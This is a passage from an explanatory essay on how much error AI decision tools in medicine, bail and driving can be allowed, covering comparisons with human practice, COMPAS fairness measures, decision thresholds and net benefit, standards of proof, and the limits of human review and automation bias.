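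Waymo's robotaxis seem to meet this standard by a wide margin. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries, though the last figure is based on only a handful of crashes. The researchers worked for Waymo, but the paper was published in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

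That mileage is too small for a comparison of deaths. American drivers cause roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect them to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who compare doctors to human drivers, claim that people driving cars with automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo's cars would. Waymo's results on injuries make a large difference in deaths plausible but can't confirm its size.

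RAND's 10% reduction in deaths would be even harder to verify. To distinguish it from chance, a company would need to drive around 30 billion miles, the distance over which human drivers cause about 350 deaths. No company could do that before selling its cars, so regulators have to rely on more common events such as injuries, and a car has to be considerably safer than human drivers before anyone can be sure that it is safer.

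### Choosing what to compare the model with

A developer can make a mediocre model look good by comparing it with a weak alternative. In 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system in the JAMA article found the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Few doctors would handle a difficult case that way.

The size of a model's advantage can also depend on which doctors it is compared with. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes MIRA, a German system that works through emergency cases in a simulated hospital record. MIRA was right on 87.8% of 311 cases. Four experienced specialists were right 78.1% of the time, and a mixed team of specialists and doctors still in training 71.1%. MIRA's lead is about 10 points over the specialists and 17 over the mixed team. A hospital where trainees see most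 emergency patients at night might reasonably use the larger figure for the night shift and the smaller one for the day.

The test itself can also favour the machine. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes an experiment that altered exam questions without changing the clinical reasoning they required. The accuracy of leading AI systems fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third. Other studies found similar falls when the AI had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as new details emerged. This research dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. They may also improve on the results in AI's favour, since The Decoder notes that MIRA runs on a model that is already out of date.

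Self-driving cars are usually compared with the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. A robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober. Waymo's advantage over careful drivers is probably smaller than 92%, though nothing suggests it would disappear.

Supporters of the standard can accept all of these objections, because they are objections to particular comparisons. The right comparison is with whatever would happen to this patient or defendant without the model. A model that is worse than a specialist might still be worth using for a patient who would otherwise wait three months for a diagnosis, but not for one who could see the specialist today.

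It also makes sense to compare a model with cheap alternatives that nobody uses yet. COMPAS is right slightly more often than one untrained person, but Dressel and Farid's formula, which uses only two facts, and the short CORELS list of rules are right about as often as COMPAS. A court that had relied on unaided guesses could therefore get the same improvement for free instead of buying COMPAS.

### Better on average and worse for some

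Suppose 900 of a hospital's 1,000 emergency patients belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority. The nurse misses 16% of each group, or 160 patients in all. A tool misses 8% of the majority (72 patients) and 28% of the minority (28 patients), or 100 in all. The tool misses far fewer patients overall, but it nearly doubles a minority patient's risk of being missed.

The hospital would discover this only by counting errors separately for each group. It could then use the tool for the majority and keep the nurse for everyone else, which would miss 88 patients, fewer than using either alone. If treating groups differently is unlawful or unpopular, the hospital could instead have the nurse check every patient the tool clears, though this would mean more work and more false alarms.

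MASAI gives some reassurance on this point. The gain in sensitivity was similar across ages and levels of breast density. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports that sensitivity rose from 60% to 71.1% for women with extremely dense breasts. Tumours are hardest to see in such breasts, so the gain reached the women whom usual practice served worst. But the trial took place in one country and, as the medical news site AJMC (2026) notes, did not record race or ethnicity. A hospital with a different mix of patients can't tell from these results whether the AI works equally well for all of them.

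COMPAS is the best-known example of unequal errors. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. The table converts ProPublica's percentages into numbers per 1,000 defendants of each race.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 510 | 390 |
| Rearrested, with a medium or high score | 367 | 204 |
| Not rearrested | 490 | 610 |
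| Not rearrested, with a medium or high score | 220 | 143 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score means about the same for both groups, as the last row shows. Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that the measures are tied together:

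false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity,

where p is the share of the group who are rearrested and PPV is the positive predictive value. For black defendants this gives 0.51/0.49 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72, or about 44%, and for white defendants about 23%. To bring the black rate down to 23% without changing the PPV, the sensitivity for black defendants would have to fall from 72% to about 38%. So as long as rearrest rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no score can be equal on all three measures. The rearrest rates themselves may differ partly because police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour.

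The comparative standard also requires asking whether people would treat black and white defendants more equally than the model does. Dressel and Farid's participants read descriptions that left out race, yet their majority votes had a false positive rate of 37% for black defendants and 27% for white ones. COMPAS had a wider gap on the same cases, with rates of 40% and 25%, but in a sample of this size the difference could be chance. The participants were not judges, but their results give reason to doubt that the disparity would go away if a court stopped using the score. Kleinberg and colleagues found that with their model, New York could reduce missed court dates and jail a smaller share of black and Hispanic defendants than its judges did, so a court does not always have to choose between accuracy and a smaller racial gap.

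### When neither option is acceptable

A model can be better than a bad practice and still not be good enough. If judges are wrong about a third of the defendants they jail and a model is wrong about a quarter, a defendant can object to both. The comparison shows that the model is preferable to the judges, but not whether anyone should be jailed on a prediction that is wrong this often.

Supporters of the standard reply that somebody has to decide. A hospital, for example, must either treat a patient with chest pain or send them home. The argument is weaker for bail, because a court can reduce the risk that a defendant misses court instead of predicting it better. Many people miss court because they forget the date or misunderstand the summons. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) found that text-message reminders in New York City reduced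 missed court dates by about 21%, without jailing anyone. That is close to the 24.7% reduction that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated their model could achieve by changing who goes to jail. The people who got the messages had summonses for minor offences, so reminders may do less for defendants on serious charges.

Comparing the model with the judge would not have revealed this option, because both work on the assumption that the court's task is to choose whom to jail. But a third option counts against the model only if a court will adopt it.

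## The view that the cost of each kind of error sets the limit

A model clearly improves on current practice if it makes fewer errors of every kind, but many models make fewer of one kind and more of another. A new test might find ten more cancers and cause 200 more needless biopsies. To judge whether the test is an improvement, a hospital has to decide how many needless biopsies it would accept to find one more cancer.

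Many statisticians think that this decision also settles how much error is acceptable. They hold that no single figure, such as 90% or 99%, suits every task, because the limit depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Respondents in the Swedish survey reasoned partly this way when they accepted many needless referrals but few missed emergencies.

### The probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile

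Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for an infection and can't run any more tests. The patient has the infection with probability p. Treatment brings a benefit B if the patient has the infection, and does harm H, such as side effects, if the patient does not. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H, so the doctor should treat if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H/(H + B).

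The fraction H/(H + B) is the threshold probability, at which treating and not treating are equally good. If the benefit is nine times as large as the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%.

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced this formula in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes it as one of the most important advances in medical decision-making. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worth its risks only between the two, where the result could change what the doctor does.

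B is the benefit of the treatment, not the harm of the disease, so it depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking only at a risk above 10%, because at 10% it prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients and harms the same number. For a drug with the same side effect that lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A patient with a 7% risk should therefore take the second drug but not the first, although the predicted risk is the same.

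### Comparing two models by net benefit

Vickers and Elkin turned the threshold probability into a way of scoring models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure is

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × pt/(1 − pt),

where n is the number of people, TP the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and pt the threshold probability. The last fraction equals H/B, the harm of one false positive divided by the benefit of one true positive. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Vickers and colleagues compare this to the accounts of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and who has to convert one currency into the other before subtracting.

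Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Model A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, while model B has 60% and 95%. The table compares the two models with treating everyone and treating no one.

| | Ill people treated | Healthy people treated | Overall accuracy | Net benefit at pt = 10% | Net benefit at pt = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 270 | 72% | 0.060 | −0.180 |
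| Model B | 60 | 45 | 91.5% | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 | −0.800 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, model A's net benefit is 0.090 − 0.270 × 1/9, or 0.060. That is as good as finding 60 ill people among the 1,000 without treating anyone needlessly. Model B's net benefit is 0.055, so model A is more useful even though its overall accuracy is almost 20 percentage points lower. At a threshold of 50%, model B is better, and using model A is worse than treating no one.

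Model A finds 30 more ill people than model B but treats 225 more healthy ones, or 7.5 for each extra ill person it finds. A doctor should choose model A if they would accept treating nine healthy people to find one more ill person, and model B if they would accept treating only one. The two models are equally good at a threshold of 1/8.5, or about 12%.

The default strategies, treating everyone and treating no one, are best at extreme thresholds. If the treatment is nearly harmless and the threshold is below about 1.6%, treating everyone is better than using model A, which spares 630 healthy people from treatment but misses ten ill ones. Above about 57%, treating no one is better than using model B.

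Overall accuracy is therefore the right measure only if a false alarm is exactly as bad as a missed illness. A threshold of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad, and at that threshold the gap in net benefit between the two models (0.195) matches the gap in accuracy (19.5 percentage points). Requiring a minimum sensitivity has a similar weakness. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* criticises the rule that a cancer test must find at least 90% of cases, because the rule ignores how many false alarms would result. That rule would select model A and reject model B even if treatment for the disease were very harmful.

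The formula leaves out the trouble and risk of using the model. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 50, they subtract 1/50, or 0.02, from the model's net benefit. If model A needed a test this burdensome and model B did not, model A's net benefit at a threshold of 10% would fall to 0.040, and model B would be the better choice.

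### A model for ovarian tumours

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* applies these measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Of the 894 women in the test, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended cut-off of 10%, ADNEX classified 578 women as high risk, of whom 164 had a benign tumour, and missed 20 women with a malignant tumour.

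Although ADNEX was right about only 79% of the women, its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The difference looks small because almost half the women had cancer, so advanced surgery for everyone was already a fairly good policy. This difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 of every 100 women needless advanced surgery without missing any cancers.

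The test also showed that judging a model by overall accuracy alone can favour faulty estimates. ADNEX's estimates were too low for these women, and 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. After the researchers corrected the estimates, overall accuracy at the 10% cut-off got markedly worse, because the higher estimates put more women with benign tumours above the cut-off.

Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for this decision. At 5%, a surgeon would accept 19 needless operations for each necessary one, and at 40% only 1.5. Despite this wide difference in values, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either default strategy at every threshold in the range, so the clinicians could agree that the model is useful without agreeing on a threshold. Vickers and Elkin's method is to plot net benefit across all reasonable thresholds and see whether one option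 is always best. Over the same range, some clinicians would prefer model A above and others model B.

### Blackstone's ratio and the standard of proof

A criminal court faces a decision of the same form. Here B is the benefit of convicting a guilty defendant instead of acquitting them, and H is the harm of convicting an innocent one. If H is ten times B, the court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold is about 83% if H is five times B, and about 99% if H is a hundred times B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, papers by Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969) began this use of decision theory.

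Courts avoid such percentages. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) note that courts refuse to define "reasonable doubt" but readily endorse precise ratios of errors. The best-known ratio comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Surveys have found that interpretations of "reasonable doubt" vary widely among both lay people and lawyers, so one jury may convict a defendant whom another would acquit on almost the same facts.

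Many legal scholars have derived the 91% threshold from Blackstone's remark. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that this is a mistake if the remark is about how many errors of each kind courts should make. The threshold follows from how much worse it is to convict an innocent defendant than to acquit a guilty one, but the number of each error also depends on how well juries can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and on how many defendants are guilty.

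Take two courts that each try 1,000 people and convict only above 91%.

| | First court | Second court |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants the court convicts | 900, each 95% likely to be guilty | 500, each 99% likely to be guilty |
| Innocent people among them | 45 | 5 |
| Defendants the court acquits | 100, each 20% likely to be guilty | 500, each 60% likely to be guilty |
| Guilty people among them | 20 | 300 |
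| Guilty people acquitted for each innocent person convicted | 0.4 | 60 |

Both courts apply the ten-to-one weighting correctly, but the first wrongly convicts more than twice as many people as it wrongly acquits. It could reach Blackstone's ratio by releasing about 300 of the people it convicted, chosen at random. That would spare 15 innocent people and free 282 guilty ones, or about 19 guilty people for each innocent person spared, while the court's weighting justifies freeing only ten. DeKay concludes that the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of errors, not using a threshold.

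A fixed ratio also doesn't show how many errors there are. A country with 10 false convictions and 100 false acquittals a year has the same ratio as one with 10,000 and 100,000. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) instead proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with the risk of becoming the victim of someone whom a court wrongly acquitted.

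The same reasoning applies to bail. ProPublica's figures imply that if a court jailed everyone with a medium or high COMPAS score, it would jail only about 1.7 black defendants who would have been rearrested for each black defendant who would not. The ratio for white defendants is about 1.4. Jailing everyone with these scores is worthwhile only if jailing one person needlessly is less than about 1.7 times as bad as preventing one rearrest is good, or 1.4 times for white defendants, so a weighting of ten to one would rule it out.

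Someone could defend a lower weighting for bail, since a few weeks in jail do less harm than years in prison. But preventing a rearrest for a minor offence is also worth less than convicting a violent offender. A COMPAS score is a rank, so a judge would need to know how often people with that score are rearrested before applying any threshold to it.

Some philosophers and lawyers deny that a high probability of guilt is enough to convict someone. Suppose 100 prisoners are in a yard and 95 of them attack a guard, but nobody can tell which 95. Each prisoner is 95% likely to be guilty, which is above the 91% threshold, but most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on this evidence alone. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* calls this problem the proof paradox. If the intuition is right, the costs of errors set only a minimum for the strength of evidence, and a court must also have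 evidence about the particular defendant. A risk score based on how similar people behaved may never provide such evidence, however accurate it is.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have made a more general version of the argument. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough. He argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

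Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report how probable each one is and let others weigh the consequences of error. For medical AI, this would mean the software shows a probability and the doctor and patient decide what to do.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) shows why this may not remove the problem. She discusses studies in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Experts disagreed about some slides. If pathologists call every borderline slide a tumour, dioxin looks more dangerous and regulators may be too strict, but if they call none of them tumours, it looks safer than it is. The consequences of each kind of error therefore matter when pathologists classify the slides, before anyone calculates a probability.

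Developers of diagnostic models face the same choice when they label their training data. Suppose pathologists label 1,000 old scans, and 100 are borderline. If they label all 100 as cancer, the model will learn to give similar scans a high probability of cancer, and if they label them all as healthy, a low one. A doctor who later sees "30% risk" cannot tell how the pathologists labeled the borderline scans. The developer can reduce this problem by using a more objective outcome, such as whether the patient had a confirmed cancer within two years, or by recording the experts' disagreement instead of forcing a single label.

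Inductive risk gives a reason to doubt that any accuracy requirement can be purely technical, because somebody has to judge which mistakes matter more. If the hospital does not make that judgment, the choice of labels and cut-off will determine by default how the mistakes are weighted. Douglas's argument concerns how to handle uncertainty. It does not justify scientists reporting whatever suits their values, or a developer hiding known errors because they are embarrassing.

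### Wrongs that may have no exchange rate

Anyone who accepts criminal trials accepts some false convictions, because no evidence is perfect. Some people will object that convicting an innocent person is a wrong that no number of correct convictions can make up for. If that means the harm is infinite, the threshold becomes 100%, and a court could never convict anyone.

A more careful version is that the state wrongs an innocent defendant if it convicts on weak evidence or through an unfair procedure, but not if it convicts on strong evidence after a fair trial. This position is reasonable and can rule out some actions whatever their benefits, such as jailing people for a crime that only a statistical model predicts. For actions this doesn't rule out, the court still has to decide how strong the evidence must be, and it is hard to see how a court could do that without considering how much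 harm each kind of mistake does.

It is also hard to say how much worse one kind of error is than the other. A doctor may not know whether a missed cancer is 9 or 15 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can use a model without some threshold. If a model estimates a 40% risk of cancer and no one can say whether that is high enough for a biopsy, the estimate is useless. They suggest counting up from a risk of 2% and down from 98% until the doctor is no longer sure what to do. In their example, the doctor would not do more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer, which means a threshold of 10%.

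However, doctors do not seem to follow the formula very closely. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds often look implausibly different from those that doctors use, and that this is one reason it has not been widely adopted. They suggest that doctors may be weighing harms and benefits differently from the people who did the calculation, in which case the formula needs better inputs. People also often depart from the theory of rational choice behind the formula, for example because they fear regret. If that explains the difference, it may be the doctors who should change, although a threshold can't help patients if doctors won't use it.

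### Cut-offs that developers choose

Programmers, rather than doctors or patients, often set the cut-off in diagnostic software. *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes how such software typically calculates the probability that a spot on a scan is cancer and recommends follow-up if the probability is above a cut-off, for instance 80%. The doctor sees only the recommendation. The same problem arises with police face recognition.

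An 80% cut-off would be a strange choice because, by Pauker and Kassirer's formula, it makes sense only if a needless follow-up is four times as bad as finding a cancer is good. Vickers and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to demand a risk of more than 20% before a prostate biopsy, even though the biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis. Stanford HAI's 80% figure is only an illustration, but a doctor who never sees the cut-off could not notice that it was far too high.

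Developers may not realise that they are judging how bad each kind of error is when they choose a cut-off. A common method is to choose the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* points out that this amounts to a threshold probability equal to the base rate. This implies that a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm if 10% of patients are ill, and 99 times as bad if 1% are. The ratio changes with how common the illness is among the people tested, even if the disease and its treatment are the same.

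Each kind of error is also worse for some parties than for others. A needless scan costs an insurer money, while a missed cancer mostly harms the patient, so an insurer that chose the cut-off for its own benefit would set it too high. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports that health insurers already use AI to decide which care to authorise, and that patients and clinicians have sued over denials they consider unjust.

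A language model may have no cut-off to inspect. If someone describes chest pain to a chatbot, its advice to call an ambulance or wait until morning reflects some balance between missed emergencies and false alarms, but that balance might not have been chosen explicitly. Isaac Kohane of Harvard argues that the most important ethical choices come when people give feedback that teaches a system how to respond and whose perspective to put first. A hospital could still estimate the chatbot's balance by describing to it many patients with known risks and recording the risk at which its advice changes.

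### Cut-offs set from each patient's values

Even a well-chosen cut-off may be wrong for a particular patient. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with young children, who wants to find any lethal cancer while it is curable, with an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. The first might want a biopsy at a 5% risk of aggressive prostate cancer and the second only at 15%. If both have a 10% risk, it would be right for the first man to have the biopsy and for the second to decline it.

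Djulbegovic and colleagues add these preferences to the formula. In the heart attack example, the threshold becomes

v × (risk of the side effect)/(relative reduction in heart attacks),

where v is how bad the patient considers the side effect compared with a heart attack. With a 1% risk and a reduction of a tenth, a patient who considers them equally bad has a threshold of 10%. For a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad it is 20%, and for one who considers it half as bad it is 5%.

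The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors propose that medical AI should take account of how much each patient fears different errors. According to Stanford HAI, patients would answer a short questionnaire before an examination about their fear of missed diagnoses, false alarms and unnecessary treatment. One question might ask whether they would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than risk a missed cancer.

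Software could then calculate a personal cut-off and make a recommendation without a doctor, but Creel and her co-authors advise against this. They prefer that the software show the probability to the doctor, who would use it together with the patient's answers. Patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University also rejected leaving the doctor out.

A questionnaire would need careful testing, since people may answer differently if a question mentions a 90% chance of survival instead of a 10% chance of death. Many patients also don't know that screening can find cancers that would never have harmed them, and may underestimate the harm of a false alarm or needless treatment. It would help to check patients' answers against the threshold those answers imply. Stanford HAI suggests that a patient who dislikes treatment might have a cut-off of 90%, but this would mean that a needless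 follow-up is nine times as bad as finding a cancer is good. Few patients would probably agree to this if a doctor explained it.

Personal cut-offs are also less suitable when a patient's choice can harm other people. A patient with tuberculosis who goes untreated can infect others, and a patient who insists on a scan when their risk is very low may delay someone else's. In such cases a hospital could let patients choose a cut-off within a limited range.

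A criminal court can't let defendants choose the threshold, because every defendant would ask for 100%. DeKay quotes the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) that courts must fix the standard of proof in advance for each type of proceeding, not case by case. A court that uses a risk score should therefore set its cut-off publicly and justify the weight it gives each kind of error to people who may disagree.

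Patients can benefit from choosing their own thresholds only if the model's probabilities are about right. Vickers and colleagues imagine a model that ranks patients correctly but gives every risk as a tenth of its true value. A man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that it was 4%. If his threshold for a biopsy was 10%, he would decline one he would have wanted had he known his real risk.

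## The view that errors are acceptable if people can catch them

Many people think a fallible model is safe enough if it only gives advice, a competent person checks the advice before anyone acts on it, and the patient or defendant can challenge the result. For example, if a model puts a man's risk of cancer at 4% when it is really 40%, he may still get his biopsy, because a doctor who examines him may see that 4% looks too low. Safety then depends on how many of the model's errors the person checking them misses.

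Several laws rely on this idea, the best known being Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the wording as of July 2026, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse any output, stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule.

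The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight don't apply yet. According to an annotated copy of *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including many in policing and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by EU safety laws. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), which warns that the usual methods of testing compliance can't easily show whether oversight is effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on developers and so neglects causes of automation bias that lie in a system's design and in the setting where people use it.

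Article 14 does not give the patient or defendant a right to challenge a result. The EU's data protection law does, but mainly for important decisions that software makes alone.

Human review is popular with doctors and patients. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of surveyed physicians wanted to keep the final say over an AI's recommendations. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (MacKenzie, 2026) describes a study in which US adults chose between imaginary medical visits. A clinician's presence made them 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that used AI, although the AI's accuracy mattered more to them.

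### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer catches and corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share o of the correct outputs. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o.

If a model is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but also overrides 3% of its correct outputs, review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 200 of them but introduces 285 new ones by overriding some of the 9,500 correct outputs, which leaves 585 errors.

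Review lowers the error rate only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × o, which is the same as

c/o > (1 − e)/e.

If a model is wrong 5% of the time, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. The table shows how this requirement rises as the model becomes more accurate.

| Model's error rate | Error rate after review by the same person (c = 40%, o = 3%) | Value that c/o must exceed for review to help |
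|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 4 |
| 10% | 8.7% | 9 |
| 5% | 5.85% | 19 |
| 1% | 3.57% | 99 |

This reviewer helps only if the model is wrong more than about 7% of the time. So the argument that people will catch the errors is strongest for poor models, which a hospital has the least reason to buy.

The formula counts every error equally, but a hospital may not want to. Suppose the 200 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 285 new ones were needless biopsies. A doctor who would accept nine needless biopsies to find one cancer should then favor the review.

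### How often clinicians catch a wrong output

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the final error rates that the formula gives, using the study's results as estimates of c and o, for an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, as in those 40 cases, and for one that is wrong 5% of the time.

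| Radiologists | Right when the AI was wrong (c) | Wrong when the AI was right (o) | Final error rate if e = 30% | Final error rate if e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% | 22% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% | 20% |

The AI was wrong nearly a third of the time, yet only the very experienced radiologists did better than the AI alone, and only by one point. With a good AI, all three groups would have made the results much worse.

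These figures probably exaggerate the problem in practice. A radiologist who was off by one BI-RADS category counted as wrong even if the woman would have received much the same care. Sánchez also points out that the AI was simulated, that it made far more errors than systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' answers had no real consequences. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice misleads radiologists at every level of experience, but not of how often this happens in a clinic.

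A smaller study used a real commercial AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then again with it at least six weeks later. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. But they did better with the AI on cases where it had raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it.

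So c may depend on the kind of error. A reader can inspect and dismiss a false mark on an image, but has no mark to check when the system misses a cancer. The researchers suggest that developers should aim above all to reduce misses. Lowering the cut-off to do this usually produces more marks, and readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over cases with none.

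Not every study finds that experts are easily misled. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI wrongly marked a bulge, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group had only three readers and 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune. But both this study and the one by Dratsch and colleagues suggest that it matters who does the checking.

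Written advice can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other doctors.

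If the errors made no difference in the three cases without them, the doctors who were shown errors were right in about 62% of the cases with them. They would have caught errors more often than any group of radiologists in the mammography experiment, but deliberate, clinically significant errors would still have got past trained doctors more than a third of the time. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

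Doctors don't seem to be more gullible towards machines than towards human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If a hospital replaces the AI with a consultant's opinion, its doctors may therefore find the consultant's errors about as hard to catch.

### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

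A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only the usual reference sources. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Supporters of autonomous AI use results like these to question whether a human should stay in the loop. In a JAMA article described by EMARKETER, Emanuel, the Khoslas and Baker-Butler argue that keeping one there may eventually make care worse, because AI alone could do better than a doctor who uses it.

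Goh's trial doesn't establish this. The doctors had to question GPT-4 themselves rather than review a finished answer, so some may have got poor answers because they asked poor questions. The trial used only six cases, all tidy written summaries. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in doctors' performance, and that the benefit may be larger when doctors get training or when the AI is part of a collaborative workflow. These trials also used models that are now old. A newer model would probably score higher alone, but that wouldn't show whether doctors would make better use of it.

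The MASAI breast screening trial can't settle the matter either, because without a group of women whose mammograms were read by AI alone, it could not measure what the radiologists contributed. For a few narrow tasks, AI already works without a reviewer. Sánchez describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in 900 patients, with no specialist checking its results. Before adding a specialist to such a system, a hospital should find out whether the specialist would improve those figures.

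### Errors are harder to catch when they are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in pictures of luggage missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Someone who almost never finds anything learns to stop looking sooner and becomes more inclined to answer "no" when unsure.

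The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, in which half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

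A more accurate AI gives its reviewer fewer errors to find, and the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors when the model is wrong one time in ten, but only 30% when it is wrong one time in 100. The reviewer still misses fewer errors with the better model, 0.7% of cases instead of 4%. But review now corrects errors in only 0.3% of cases, and if the reviewer still wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs, it introduces errors in about 3% of cases.

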